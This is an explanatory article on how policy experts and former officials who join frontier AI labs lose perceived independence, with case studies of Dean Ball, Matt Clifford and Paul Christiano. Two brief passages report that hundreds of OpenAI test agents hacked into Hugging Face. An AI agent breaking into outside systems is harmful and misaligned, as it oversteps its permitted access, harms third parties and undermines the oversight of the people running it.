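# How joining a frontier AI lab affects the perceived independence of policy experts

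## Who moves between AI policy and the frontier labs?

AI policy is the work of deciding how governments and companies should develop, sell and restrict artificial intelligence. People in the field draft laws, advise ministers, test AI models for dangerous abilities, publish studies at think tanks and write newsletters. Much of what they study is inside a few frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs have a great deal of money, know things about their models that outsiders don't, and have hired many of the people whose job was to judge them.

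The revolving door is the usual name for the movement of people between public or watchdog roles and the industry those roles oversee or criticise. Moves in both directions raise concerns. An official who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it beforehand, and a company's former employee who becomes a regulator may still own its shares. Both have a conflict of interest, a situation in which a personal stake could sway a judgement that others rely on. The conflict exists because of the person's position, even if it never changes what they write.

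Perceived independence is how far an audience believes that a speaker's judgement is free of such a stake. It can fall while the judgement stays the same. If a think-tank scholar has argued for five years that governments should test AI models before release, and a lab that also favours testing hires her, many readers will give her argument less weight when she republishes it word for word a week later, though her belief hasn't changed. But if she had cut a paragraph criticising that lab three months earlier, when nobody else knew about her job offer, she would have lost some actual independence while her readers still trusted her completely.

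What a person believes, what they say in public and how others interpret it can therefore differ. Anyone can read what the scholar publishes, and a survey can measure what readers think of it. Her beliefs are much harder to determine, and the arguments over the revolving door are mostly about beliefs.

### The kinds of move

Officials who leave government for a lab are the best-documented group. Katrina Mulligan, a senior Defense Department official under President Biden, now runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. The Revolving Door Project, an American advocacy group that tracks corporate influence over the executive branch, named her in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026).

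Other recruits come from think tanks and the press. Jack Clark, who writes the AI newsletter Import AI, left journalism for OpenAI in 2016, became its policy director and later co-founded Anthropic, as the Mexican magazine Expansión recounted in *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026). The most debated recent case is Dean Ball, a commentator and former White House adviser whom OpenAI hired in June 2026.

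Some people leave a lab and later test its products for the government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, and later led safety work at the US government's AI testing body. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation (Financial News, *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director*, 2026). Others leave to become critics, as the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo did when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024.

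Some people hold two posts at once, one of which may be a seat on a lab's board. Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025) identifies speaker Tarun Chhabra, formerly of the National Security Council, as both Anthropic's head of national security and a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, and Anthropic's advisory council includes a former senator and a former deputy director of the CIA, according to Constantin (2026), *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

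One career can include several of these types. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a large Washington think tank, until July 2026. From January 2026 he also served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a four-person body meant to hold the company to its public mission. He gave up that seat to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. In 2025 he had co-led a study that informed SB 53, a California law that requires high-revenue AI developers to report on their safety standards and incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill. He joined the trust after the study, so the known dates suggest he held no formal post at Anthropic while he worked on it. Readers who know his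 present job may still discount the study, so joining a lab can reduce the credibility of work a person finished earlier.

### How many people have moved

*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), a list by the Revolving Door Project, is the closest thing to a full register of moves between AI policy and the frontier labs. When it was published on 3 August 2026, it listed 98 senior Biden-era staff who had gone on to AI companies. By 12 August the group put the figure at over 100. Andrea Beaty, who has the tracker's byline, last updated it on 16 September.

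Researchers searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and who now worked for an AI company or sat on its board. They judged seniority by job title and scope of work, included political appointees, and checked each career against professional biographies and government records. A company qualified if it depended significantly on AI, beyond using AI products. Those that qualified included large cloud providers, chatbot makers, defence contractors, chip manufacturers, lobby groups, consultancies with AI clients, start-ups, and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI.

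The figure of 98 is therefore not the number of former officials at frontier labs. In its August newsletter, the group counted 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, 9 at Meta and 3 at the defence software company Palantir. It gave no figure for Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 36 of just over 100 names, about a third.

The Revolving Door Project wants a future Democratic administration to keep the people on its list out of senior jobs, especially in AI policy and procurement. That aim explains why the list covers only one administration of one party, but anyone can check the names against public biographies. The group published no cut-off for who counted as "senior", so another team might draw the line elsewhere. Searches of this kind also miss people who don't advertise their jobs, which would make the count too low.

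The list's main omission is how many senior Biden officials left government in total, and how many of those went to banks, law firms or universities. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether AI companies hired an unusual share or the same share that any booming industry would. The group accepts that the Trump administration's cuts to the civil service may have pushed out officials who meant to stay, but replies that there are plenty of jobs outside AI and outside government relations.

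No comparable count seems to exist for the Trump administration, only individual cases such as Ball and Chris Liddell. Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026 (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*, 2026). The Revolving Door Project covers the administration in critical profiles under the heading "AI Villains and the Trump Administration". Departures alone are a poor guide to how many people moved to the labs. Axios reported in June that the White House was losing much of its AI team (*Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026), but David Sacks, the best known of those who had left, went to a presidential advisory council.

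A count of former officials at the labs would also include people who have little to do with policy debate. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and put an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years in charge of corporate security, and Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for jobs that monitor its own staff for insider risk, as Constantin relayed from the Financial Times. These people were hired to guard against spying, so few readers will have to decide whether to trust their opinion of an AI bill.

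### The lobbying teams

The numbers on lobbying are firmer because federal law requires companies to report it every quarter. Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and named seven in-house lobbyists. Two quarters earlier it had named four, according to Legis1, a site that tracks Congress and lobbying.

All three newcomers had worked in government. One was on the staff of the House Financial Services Committee until 2012. Another spent more than a decade with Senator Murray and then served as the Biden White House's liaison to the Senate. The third, Justin Maturo, was deputy chief of staff to a member of the House until January 2026, so he went from Congress to Anthropic's lobbying team within one quarter. The filing lists no past government posts for the other four, but this is weak evidence that they had none, since one of them, Mary Croghan,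 has three and a half years of House experience according to Legis1.

Lobbying spending has risen along with the headcount. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, against $3.1 million in all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the second quarter, its highest quarterly total. Meta spent $5.99 million that quarter, yet the Revolving Door Project found only 9 former Biden officials there, compared with 22 at OpenAI. This may be because Meta built its Washington operation years ago, while the labs are still building theirs.

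Many of the labs' policy staff worked in government and then at other technology companies before joining. In April 2026 OpenAI hired lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026). In September it added three people for state-level work, including Jessica Schumer and Caulder Harvill-Childs, neither of whom would appear on a list of Biden officials. Schumer, once chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, came from Amazon, and Harvill-Childs, who had worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House, came from Meta, according to Axios's *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026).

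The consumer group Public Citizen found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, 26% of all those registered, reported work on AI issues in 2025, up 168% since 2022 (Moore, 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*). The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 and Microsoft had 63. The researchers counted anyone whose disclosures mentioned AI, autonomous systems or data centres, so the figure measures how many lobbyists work on AI and is a poor guide to who changed jobs.

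Some policy experts move to firms that have AI labs as clients. Tony Samp was the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus and now heads the AI policy practice at DLA Piper, a law firm whose clients include OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government.

### What the labs want, and what the hires want

The labs' most obvious motive for hiring from government is to gain knowledge of how it works. OpenAI hired two people from the Commerce Department's CHIPS Program Office, which ran a $39 billion investment programme for chip manufacturing, and the labs depend on chips. Anthropic's Joel Meyer, who set up the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security, now heads the company's work with federal civilian agencies. He and Mulligan are there partly to win government business, which is a different job from arguing about regulation, although critics tend to group the two together. The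 Revolving Door Project thinks all these hires are meant to secure looser rules and bigger contracts. It infers this from the hires' past jobs and the companies' lobbying, and no company has described its hiring that way.

Political contacts matter too, and they are often partisan. Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* reports that Anthropic irritated the Trump officials who worked on AI by hiring several former Biden staff in 2025, and that it spent months looking for someone to run government relations before it came close to hiring a Republican. Anthropic later chose Liddell for its board and added Ballard Partners, a firm with ties to Trump, to its outside lobbyists, which looks like a correction. OpenAI's state hires have links to both parties. These hires fit what its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls "reverse federalism", a plan to get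 large states to adopt similar AI rules until those rules amount to a national standard, as Mint explained in *OpenAI brings in political heavyweights as US states race to regulate AI*.

Labs also hire policy experts for their credibility, which is the reason the companies are happiest to talk about. An Anthropic spokesperson called Cuéllar a consensus builder, and OpenAI presented Ball as someone who would "pressure-test" its thinking, according to The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump's AI-policy architect* (2026). A reputation for independent judgement is valuable to a lab, but taking the job puts that reputation in doubt. That may be one reason some recruits keep an outside post, as Ball did at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

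Policy experts who join the labs usually talk about the stakes. Cuéllar's statement on joining Anthropic was about choices that could bring "extraordinary possibilities" or "enormous risk". The reasoning is that these decisions are being made now, and someone inside the company can help make them. Access also attracts experts, since staff can see unreleased models and internal debates that outside scholars learn of months later, if at all.

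Announcements seldom mention pay, though it very likely plays some part. Lazzaro (2024), writing in Fortune about the competition for AI specialists, assumed that government cannot match private salaries and suggested that its best pitch was the chance to do good. The labs make the same pitch and pay more. They also commonly pay partly in equity, meaning shares or share options in the company, whose value depends on how the company does. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, and OpenAI was preparing its own listing in June. A policy specialist who holds such equity has a personal financial stake in how investors react to the next AI law.

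## What happened when the commentator Dean Ball joined OpenAI?

Dean Ball's move to OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is the best-documented case of a policy commentator joining a frontier lab. He had published his opinions on AI for more than two years before taking the job and kept publishing afterwards, so readers can compare his earlier and later statements. Within weeks of his start, people with very different politics were attacking him, some for being too close to OpenAI and others for being bad for the company.

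### His work before OpenAI

Ball started his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, around the beginning of 2024. By April 2025 he also held positions at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, and Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for private governance of AI. That month he published *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), which proposed that government authorise private bodies to check AI developers. A lab that volunteered to be checked and met a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers did with its models.

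That protection would have been valuable to the labs, and the plan suited Fathom. Ball listed all three affiliations on the first page and wrote that the views were his alone. But he had a stake in AI policy long before OpenAI paid him, though it was smaller and less familiar to most readers, so treating him as a neutral baseline in 2025 is a simplification.

From April to August 2025, Ball was a senior policy adviser on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) names him as the primary author of the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for deregulation, opposed state AI laws and promoted faster construction of data centres. He then returned to think-tank work and became one of the administration's sharper critics. In February 2026, the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a "supply chain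 risk", which marks a vendor as too risky for defence contracts. Ball called this "a psychotic power grab", according to SmarterX, a company that covers AI for business readers.

### The terms he announced

Ball made the move public on 18 June 2026. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* reported it first, and Ball gave his own account in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*. From 6 July he would run a small new team called Strategic Futures, reporting to the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The team would work on catastrophic risk, AI systems that improve themselves, jobs, and relations between the labs and governments. It would draft proposals for legislation and help decide how OpenAI governs itself.

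Ball said he joined because companies will make some of the most important decisions about AI internally, and because his ideas would stay abstract as long as he was looking in from outside. He wrote that he had been thinking about "going in" for a few months when OpenAI approached him.

He also set out the conditions of the job. Nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit his newsletter, his posts on X or a book due from Penguin Press in 2027, and he could publicly disagree with the company's positions. He said he wouldn't have taken the job otherwise. But he might be unable to comment on lawsuits involving OpenAI, and he couldn't discuss future product releases or other confidential plans. He also warned that his tone might change, since he had always adjusted it to his role, but said any change would be his own choice.

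These terms are known only from Ball's description. Kwon's public statement was friendly and less specific: "We won't always agree on everything, which is a good thing." The exceptions look reasonable for any employee, but if Ball doesn't write about a lawsuit or a product, readers can't tell whether he had nothing to say, chose to be tactful, or knew something he couldn't repeat.

Ball added that he didn't expect his disagreements with OpenAI to be stark, because he had talked with its leaders for years and shared many of their goals. "That's why I took the job!" he wrote. This is a selection effect, a difference between lab staff and other people that existed before hiring. OpenAI chose someone who broadly agreed with it, and he chose OpenAI for the same reason. His later writing was therefore likely to overlap somewhat with the company's interests, even if the job changed none of his beliefs.

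Ball gave a long interview before his first day, published by The Cognitive Revolution as *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. The host, Nathan Labenz, told listeners that OpenAI hadn't asked to review the recording. Ball said that his team would be separate from the company's lobbying operation, and that he would have resigned if he had still been in the White House when the Pentagon went after Anthropic.

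Much of the early coverage was about OpenAI's influence in Washington rather than Ball's independence. Axios wrote that a company already good at dealing with Washington had gained someone who knew government. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, treated his appointment and the recruitment of a well-known Google researcher as preparation for OpenAI's stock-market listing. So some readers already saw Ball as a political asset before he had written anything as an employee.

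### Kimi K3 and "regulatory risk"

In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone could download and run on their own machines. It was free and rivalled the best American models, and officials in Washington began to consider banning Chinese open models. OpenAI makes most of its money from closed models, which customers can use only through the company. Ball had worked at OpenAI for less than two weeks when he began posting about Kimi K3 on X.

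The Substack post *Open-source communism* summarises one of Ball's arguments, that open-weight models are "decelerationist", meaning they slow AI progress. He reasoned that if free models become as good as the labs' own, customers have less reason to pay the labs, investors become less willing to fund them, and the labs can afford less research.

The Substack writer disagreed, pointing out that Google, Microsoft and Meta have all given away programming languages without any trouble raising money, because the value lay in what developers built around the languages. On this view, American labs will win on products and integrations even if the models become interchangeable. The comparison is weak because a company can give away a programming language to support a product it sells much more easily than it can give away a frontier model that costs billions. The objection still gives readers a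 reason to doubt Ball's argument that is unrelated to his employer. The writer said this too, and declined to join "the people saying he's been captured by OpenAI's mind-control machine".

The trouble came from Ball's other argument, about how the government might discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. Agencies could issue informal warnings, and companies would stay away for fear of later legal problems. He noted that several agencies, including the Pentagon, had already blocked their own staff from using Chinese AI, and thought regulated companies had taken this as a signal to avoid it too.

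Accounts of this post differ. According to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*, Ball said that the administration *would* eventually settle on creating regulatory risk as "their best strategy". According to a news item on the brokerage Webull's site, he suggested that the government *could* do so, and according to SmarterX, that it *should*. Axios' version is a prediction and SmarterX's is advice. Only the advice would be a case of an OpenAI executive asking the state to hold back OpenAI's competitors.

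David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, took Ball's comment as advice. He asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, which is when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. He added that AI policy should rest on evidence and open competition. His suspicion had an obvious basis, because a rule that scared American businesses away from free Chinese models would probably lead some of them to switch to OpenAI.

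Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence, called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot" and claimed that Ball overestimated his own IQ by about 40 points. His one substantive argument was that the agencies had restricted Chinese AI through a "democratic process", not a hidden scheme.

Ball clarified in a post that same weekend that he wasn't proposing "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI" as a good idea. Soft law here means official pressure without a binding rule. His denial fits the wording that Axios reported and his complaints earlier that summer about the administration's habit of acting abruptly and informally. But a hurried reader could easily take the phrase "their best strategy" as praise, and people accused of advocacy often say they were only predicting.

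Ball then said that it had become "effectively impossible to do the kind of writing I used to do". Some people replied that readers have to discount what he writes because of his incentives. Others countered that if readers do this to everyone who works at a lab, staff will stop thinking aloud in public and have the same discussions privately, where outsiders can't contribute or object.

Both replies have merit, and the second doesn't refute the first. A reader can reasonably give less weight to Ball's word and still lose something if he stops posting. How much the distrust matters depends on the kind of claim he is making. Someone who distrusts him completely can still check his argument about investors, as the Substack writer's answer showed. His judgement of what officials are likely to do rests much more on his experience and candour, so suspicion weakens it more.

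His remark about writing is also ambiguous. It could mean that readers no longer took his arguments as his own, a loss of perceived independence, or that he now felt obliged to hold things back, a loss of actual independence. The terms he had announced in June covered only what OpenAI might do to his writing, not how strangers would read it.

### Had he said it before?

The simplest test of whether the job changed his opinions is to look at what he wrote when OpenAI wasn't paying him.

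In late 2024, Ball firmly supported open models. Researchers at Chinese military institutions had used an old version of Meta's open model Llama, and some commentators wanted Congress to give the government power to ban frontier open models. In Hyperdimensional's *On Civilizational Triumph*, Ball replied that America had come to dominate software largely by giving it away, and that the same could happen with AI. He answered "You bet" to the question of whether it would be in the closed labs' economic interest to persuade the public to support a ban. He warned that a ban would leave the most powerful technology ever developed in the hands of the largest corporations on Earth.

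Even then, he thought frontier models might one day be too dangerous to release openly. He repeated this caveat in a footnote to the April 2025 paper, writing that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks for now, but that this "could change for tomorrow's frontier".

By March 2026 Ball's doubts about open models had grown, and they were now about money as well as danger. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, he told Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute AI2, that open weights were "the insurance policy" against a government that tried to control AI. He said he was bullish on them in the long run but fairly bearish for the next five years. He also said it would be "really bleak" if models were commoditised, becoming interchangeable goods with thin profits. He had long doubted the idea of a global consortium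 that would build open models for everyone, and he called it "a socialist outcome".

Ball had already made most of his July economic argument in the June interview, after he had accepted the job at OpenAI but before he started. He described himself as a "spiritual supporter of open source" and called the economics and the national security realities "pretty rough". Lambert, who wants more open models and works for a lab that gives its models away, had just made the same economic point, saying that if everything were open, AI wouldn't be sustainable or do much for the economy. So a person could believe this without a stake in OpenAI.

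The record therefore suggests that Ball gradually cooled on open models, starting well before his first day at OpenAI. But he was considering a move to a lab for some months before June, so he may already have hoped to join one by the time of the March interview, and that hope could have swayed him towards an employer as easily as having the job. The texts from 2024 and 2025 are safer evidence, and they are also the friendliest to open models.

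Circumstances had also changed. The 2024 dispute was about an outdated version of Llama, and Ball thought then that America's lead over China was real, though not overwhelming. Kimi K3 rivalled the best paid models and was free to download, which is a stronger reason to worry about the labs' finances. A commentator at a think tank could have changed his mind in July for that reason alone. We can't know how Ball would have expressed his view had he not joined OpenAI. In 2024 he could cheerfully point out that closed labs had a financial motive to want open models banned, but by July that criticism would have applied to his own employer.

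Ball's stated view of capture had changed little. In the June interview he warned that anti-competitive moves presented as safety measures would ruin the case for any coordinated slowdown between labs. He gave the example of Anthropic, which had deliberately degraded some of its Fable model's output and called this a safeguard. The example was fair, although criticising Anthropic carried little risk for someone about to join its main rival.

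### What OpenAI did in the same month

OpenAI's behaviour in the following days is odd if Ball was speaking for the company. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, took questions about the proposed ban on Chinese models. He did not explicitly reject the ban, but he said that OpenAI believed in access and that "having more models is a good thing" (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

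The next day a group of companies published an open letter, organised by Microsoft, in favour of open weights. Eventually 235 companies signed, with OpenAI among the later ones (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories argued that closed models aren't inherently safe, and that relying on a few of them "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers" (Microsoft, 2026). This is close to what Ball had written in 2024, and much warmer towards open models than what he wrote in July. Anthropic didn't sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban.

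This suggests that Ball was not repeating an official line, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because a public letter is only part of what a company tells Washington. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both labs had warned policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, and noted that closed labs stand to gain if the government examines open ones more closely. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese progress was no argument against openness and that the US needed a "coherent national framework", but the company hadn't explained how open models would fit into it. The letter's signatories also defended distillation (training one model on another's output), which OpenAI had been warning against, though the letter distinguished legitimate uses from misappropriation.

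Forlini doubted that anyone in the debate was disinterested. She wrote that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that companies without their own models get cheaper ones. She thought OpenAI might fear a government that decides which models can be sold, since OpenAI had recently had to work closely with officials before one of its releases.

She may well be right, but her point makes it harder to use OpenAI's interests as evidence that Ball is biased. OpenAI would gain customers if businesses avoided Chinese models, but it would lose if the government got used to banning models, so a critic could explain either position by self-interest. If Ball had enthusiastically defended Kimi K3, someone could have pointed to the letter and said that he was following the company's line. The suspicion needs other evidence, such as a change in his views that coincided with the job, and the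 earlier texts don't show a clear one.

### The complaint from the White House

Later in the summer, the New York Post reported that White House officials were warning OpenAI that it had put its relationship with the administration at risk by hiring Ball. Three officials told the Post that he had exaggerated his part in the AI Action Plan. They described him as a junior to mid-level analyst whose ideas his colleagues regularly ignored, and one called him "at best a nuisance, and at worst irrelevant". Ground News' *OpenAI Strategist Dean Ball Argues Frontier AI Labs Must Counterbalance State Power* collected the Post's report alongside coverage of Ball's newer argument that the labs should act as a check on the state.

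The anonymous officials' account of Ball as a minor figure contradicts the Revolving Door Project, whose researchers hold him responsible for the same plan. In a profile on 5 August, they compared his support for overriding state AI laws with OpenAI's lobbying for the same thing. They also noted that both had opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required large AI developers to conduct safety tests and held them liable for harm. Ball didn't work at OpenAI in 2024, so his and the company's shared opposition to the bill is better evidence of a selection effect than of the company influencing him. Both sources had reasons to describe him as they did, the group as a powerful insider who went to industry and the officials as someone unimportant. His title and the documents he worked on are public, but there is no public record of how much his colleagues listened to him.

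The officials had been annoyed with Ball for some time. On 26 June, after announcing the job but before starting it, he published 35 recommendations on AI policy. He argued that the administration's supposedly voluntary testing programme for frontier models was really a licensing system, and wrote that nobody he knew in the administration had any frontier AI experience. Paul Roetzer, the founder of SmarterX, suspected that the remark about experience had hurt the most.

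OpenAI replied that Ball's job was research, not lobbying, and pointed back to Kwon's welcome in June. If OpenAI had wanted to hire an advocate who would get along with officials in Washington, the appointment was going badly. The officials' complaint is good evidence that Ball wasn't taking direction from the administration, but it doesn't show that he was independent of OpenAI, because he could disagree with the White House and still agree with his employer. The argument that frontier labs should be a check on state power is also unlikely to upset a frontier lab. Criticism of OpenAI would be better evidence of his independence from the company.

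### The autumn of 2026

Roetzer predicted that the arrangement wouldn't last. He thought the administration would keep up the pressure and that Ball would leave if OpenAI asked him to tone down his commentary. SmarterX told its readers to watch whether Ball's newsletter went quiet or grew softer on the administration.

In an October lecture at Harvard, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that the AI industry had quietly accepted a future in which machines run companies and governments, because people in the industry thought it inevitable rather than good. "I despise the silent consensus," he told the audience. On 18 November OpenAI published the lecture on its website, adapted as an essay, Ball (2026), *The Silent Consensus*, with a note at the top that the views were the author's and not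 necessarily those of OpenAI or its other employees. He was still head of Strategic Futures, four and a half months after he started.

The lecture was serious criticism of the industry that includes OpenAI. Ball told the public that AI companies have resigned themselves to the end of human control. Other parts of the talk were more comfortable for an AI company. Ball argued that believers in the consensus had overestimated how fast AI would displace people, since joblessness was much lower than they would have predicted five or ten years ago. He conceded that he could be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human ones, many principles of liberalism might not survive.

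OpenAI was willing to publish an essay attacking the industry's assumptions, which is what Ball had promised his readers in June. But it also chose that essay, and companies rarely publish criticism that hurts them. The Crimson noted that in July hundreds of OpenAI's test agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The remarks it quoted from Ball were about incidents "of this type" and how governments would end up making rules in a crisis. Detailed public criticism from Ball of how OpenAI handled the attack would have been stronger evidence of his freedom, though his own exceptions for lawsuits and confidential matters might have ruled it out.

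Ball is also unrepresentative of the hundred or so former officials and the many scholars who have taken jobs in AI. He had a large following and unusually open terms, and he had made enemies in government before he was hired. Most recruits haven't published enough for anyone to compare their views before and after, and most won't attract comments on their intelligence from an under secretary of defence. His case refutes the claim that a promise of no pre-approval is enough to keep an audience's trust, because he made that promise in public and lost part of the audience within a month. It doesn't show how often this happens or how large the loss is. It also doesn't show what he would have written about Kimi K3 if he had stayed at the think tank, which was the question behind most of the argument about him in July.

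## How are officials received when they join a lab?

Dean Ball held no government post when he joined OpenAI, so people mostly argued about whose opinions he was publishing. An official who comes straight from public office may also bring a lab confidential information, useful contacts or a public job that he means to keep. In September 2026, Matt Clifford joined Anthropic and tried to stay on as chair of a British research agency, but within five days he announced that he would give up the public post. A week after Clifford joined Anthropic, Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and kept his job as an adviser to the US government, and few people objected in public.

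### Matt Clifford and the research agency

Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the British government's strategy for AI, and advised the prime minister on AI until 2025. He had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky science with public money in fields from neurotechnology to climate, since 2022 and intended to stay on as chair after joining Anthropic. At Anthropic he would run relations with governments outside North America. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that he would work under Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar in a policy team of 70. Clifford said that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's effects, and that Anthropic took seriously people's wish for "real agency" over the technology.

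The government had already agreed to Clifford's job at Anthropic. The science minister told Parliament in a letter that officials learned of the job on 31 July and assessed whether they could manage the "actual or perceived conflicts of interest" (McDonald, 2026). In August they settled that Clifford would stand aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and could not use what he learned at ARIA to the company's advantage. The department's most senior civil servant approved the arrangement.

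The ARIA chair's new job at Anthropic became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to the AI minister. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called the Anthropic job "a global lobbying role" and said that staying on as ARIA chair created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made, how they would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict could be too serious for recusal to solve. The first half of her letter was about OpenAI's test agents hacking into Hugging Face that summer, so she was already worried about how closely the government was watching the labs.

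*Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reported that ARIA also held a commercial licence with Anthropic. The licence made the overlap concrete, though nobody accused Clifford of doing anything improper. The peer Beeban Kidron and the former MP Tom Brake also objected.

Tom Darling, who runs The New Contract, a campaign for a fair AI transition, made the most detailed case against the move in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*. His first complaint was that an Anthropic executive chairing ARIA might learn about firms his employer wanted to buy. ARIA's chair can see confidential details of what British companies are doing and what they are worth, and Anthropic buys small companies, at least four in 2026, including a biotech firm for a reported $400 million. Clifford would still know what he had read even if he recused himself from related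 decisions. The August terms forbade him to use such information, but outsiders could not have checked whether he complied.

Darling's second complaint was about Clifford's contacts. Clifford knows the senior politicians and officials who matter in British AI policy, and he got to know them as a champion of British technology. British start-ups that want government contracts will now have to compete with him. Resigning as chair of ARIA does not address this, because he keeps his contacts.

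Darling compared Clifford with Ball, who had been surprised that readers attributed his posts to OpenAI. Darling wrote that lab staff become rich, "but we don't have to take you seriously as independent actors anymore". This complaint is slightly odd in Clifford's case, because he was going to represent Anthropic to foreign governments and nobody would mistake him for a neutral voice when he did. The problem was that he would also have been speaking and deciding for ARIA.

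### Clifford's resignation

Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day. He said he didn't want the new job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but Clifford told Darling on X that nobody had asked him to resign. Stan noted that both accounts fit the facts. Clifford's first term had ended in August, which gave him a natural point to leave, but a few days before he resigned he had meant to stay.

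The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked Matt Clifford to stay on as Aria chair until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, according to Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. Darling wrote that the interim period would last six months, but Clifford and McDonald both gave the November date, so it was two months.

McDonald listed the terms for those two months. ARIA and Anthropic could not agree any partnerships. Clifford had to stand aside from any decision that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic by influencing the AI sector, even if the company wasn't directly involved. He could not use his position as chair, or appear to use it, to help Anthropic raise money or improve its public profile. If Anthropic took a public position that might conflict with his duties at ARIA, he had to raise it with officials. ARIA had to report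 to the department every fortnight on how it was applying these rules.

McDonald only outlined the August terms, so it's hard to know how much stricter the later terms were, though he called the later terms "a further set". If the ban on partnerships was new, the department had at first been willing to let ARIA make deals with its chair's employer, provided the chair left the room.

The minister said he was confident in the safeguards and asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts of interest. He didn't say when a conflict would be too serious for recusal to be enough. This was Onwurah's most useful question because the answer would also apply to the next official. Onwurah called the resignation the "right" decision but said "important questions remain".

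The department and the MPs may have been applying different tests. Officials asked whether they could write rules that would let Clifford do the job properly, while Onwurah asked whether people would have confidence in ARIA's independence. Good rules do little for that confidence if they are private and the conflict is obvious. Officials agreed the August terms a few weeks before the announcement, but the public learned of the conflict first and of the detailed safeguards only after he had resigned.

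### Paul Christiano's two posts

Christiano had moved between labs and their overseers before. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In 2024 he joined the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he designed and ran government tests of the leading companies' models.

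On 9 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano had become a full member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the for-profit company, and a non-voting observer on the company's own board. *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), an article on the Italian site TuttoTech, reports that he also joined the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the whole organisation. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Christiano's seat on it lets him question how OpenAI manages risk.

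Financial News reported that he had given up leading the government's tests but remained a senior technical adviser at a safety office in the Commerce Department. He promised to recuse himself from government work related to OpenAI, including evaluations of its models.

This is close to the arrangement Clifford had in August, and Darling's worry about information applies here too. A government adviser could see confidential test results from Anthropic or Google that would interest OpenAI. The reported recusal covers work on OpenAI, with no mention of its rivals. It isn't public whether Christiano's remaining job gives him access to such results. If it does, the safeguard is narrower than the one McDonald imposed on Clifford, which covered decisions about the wider AI sector.

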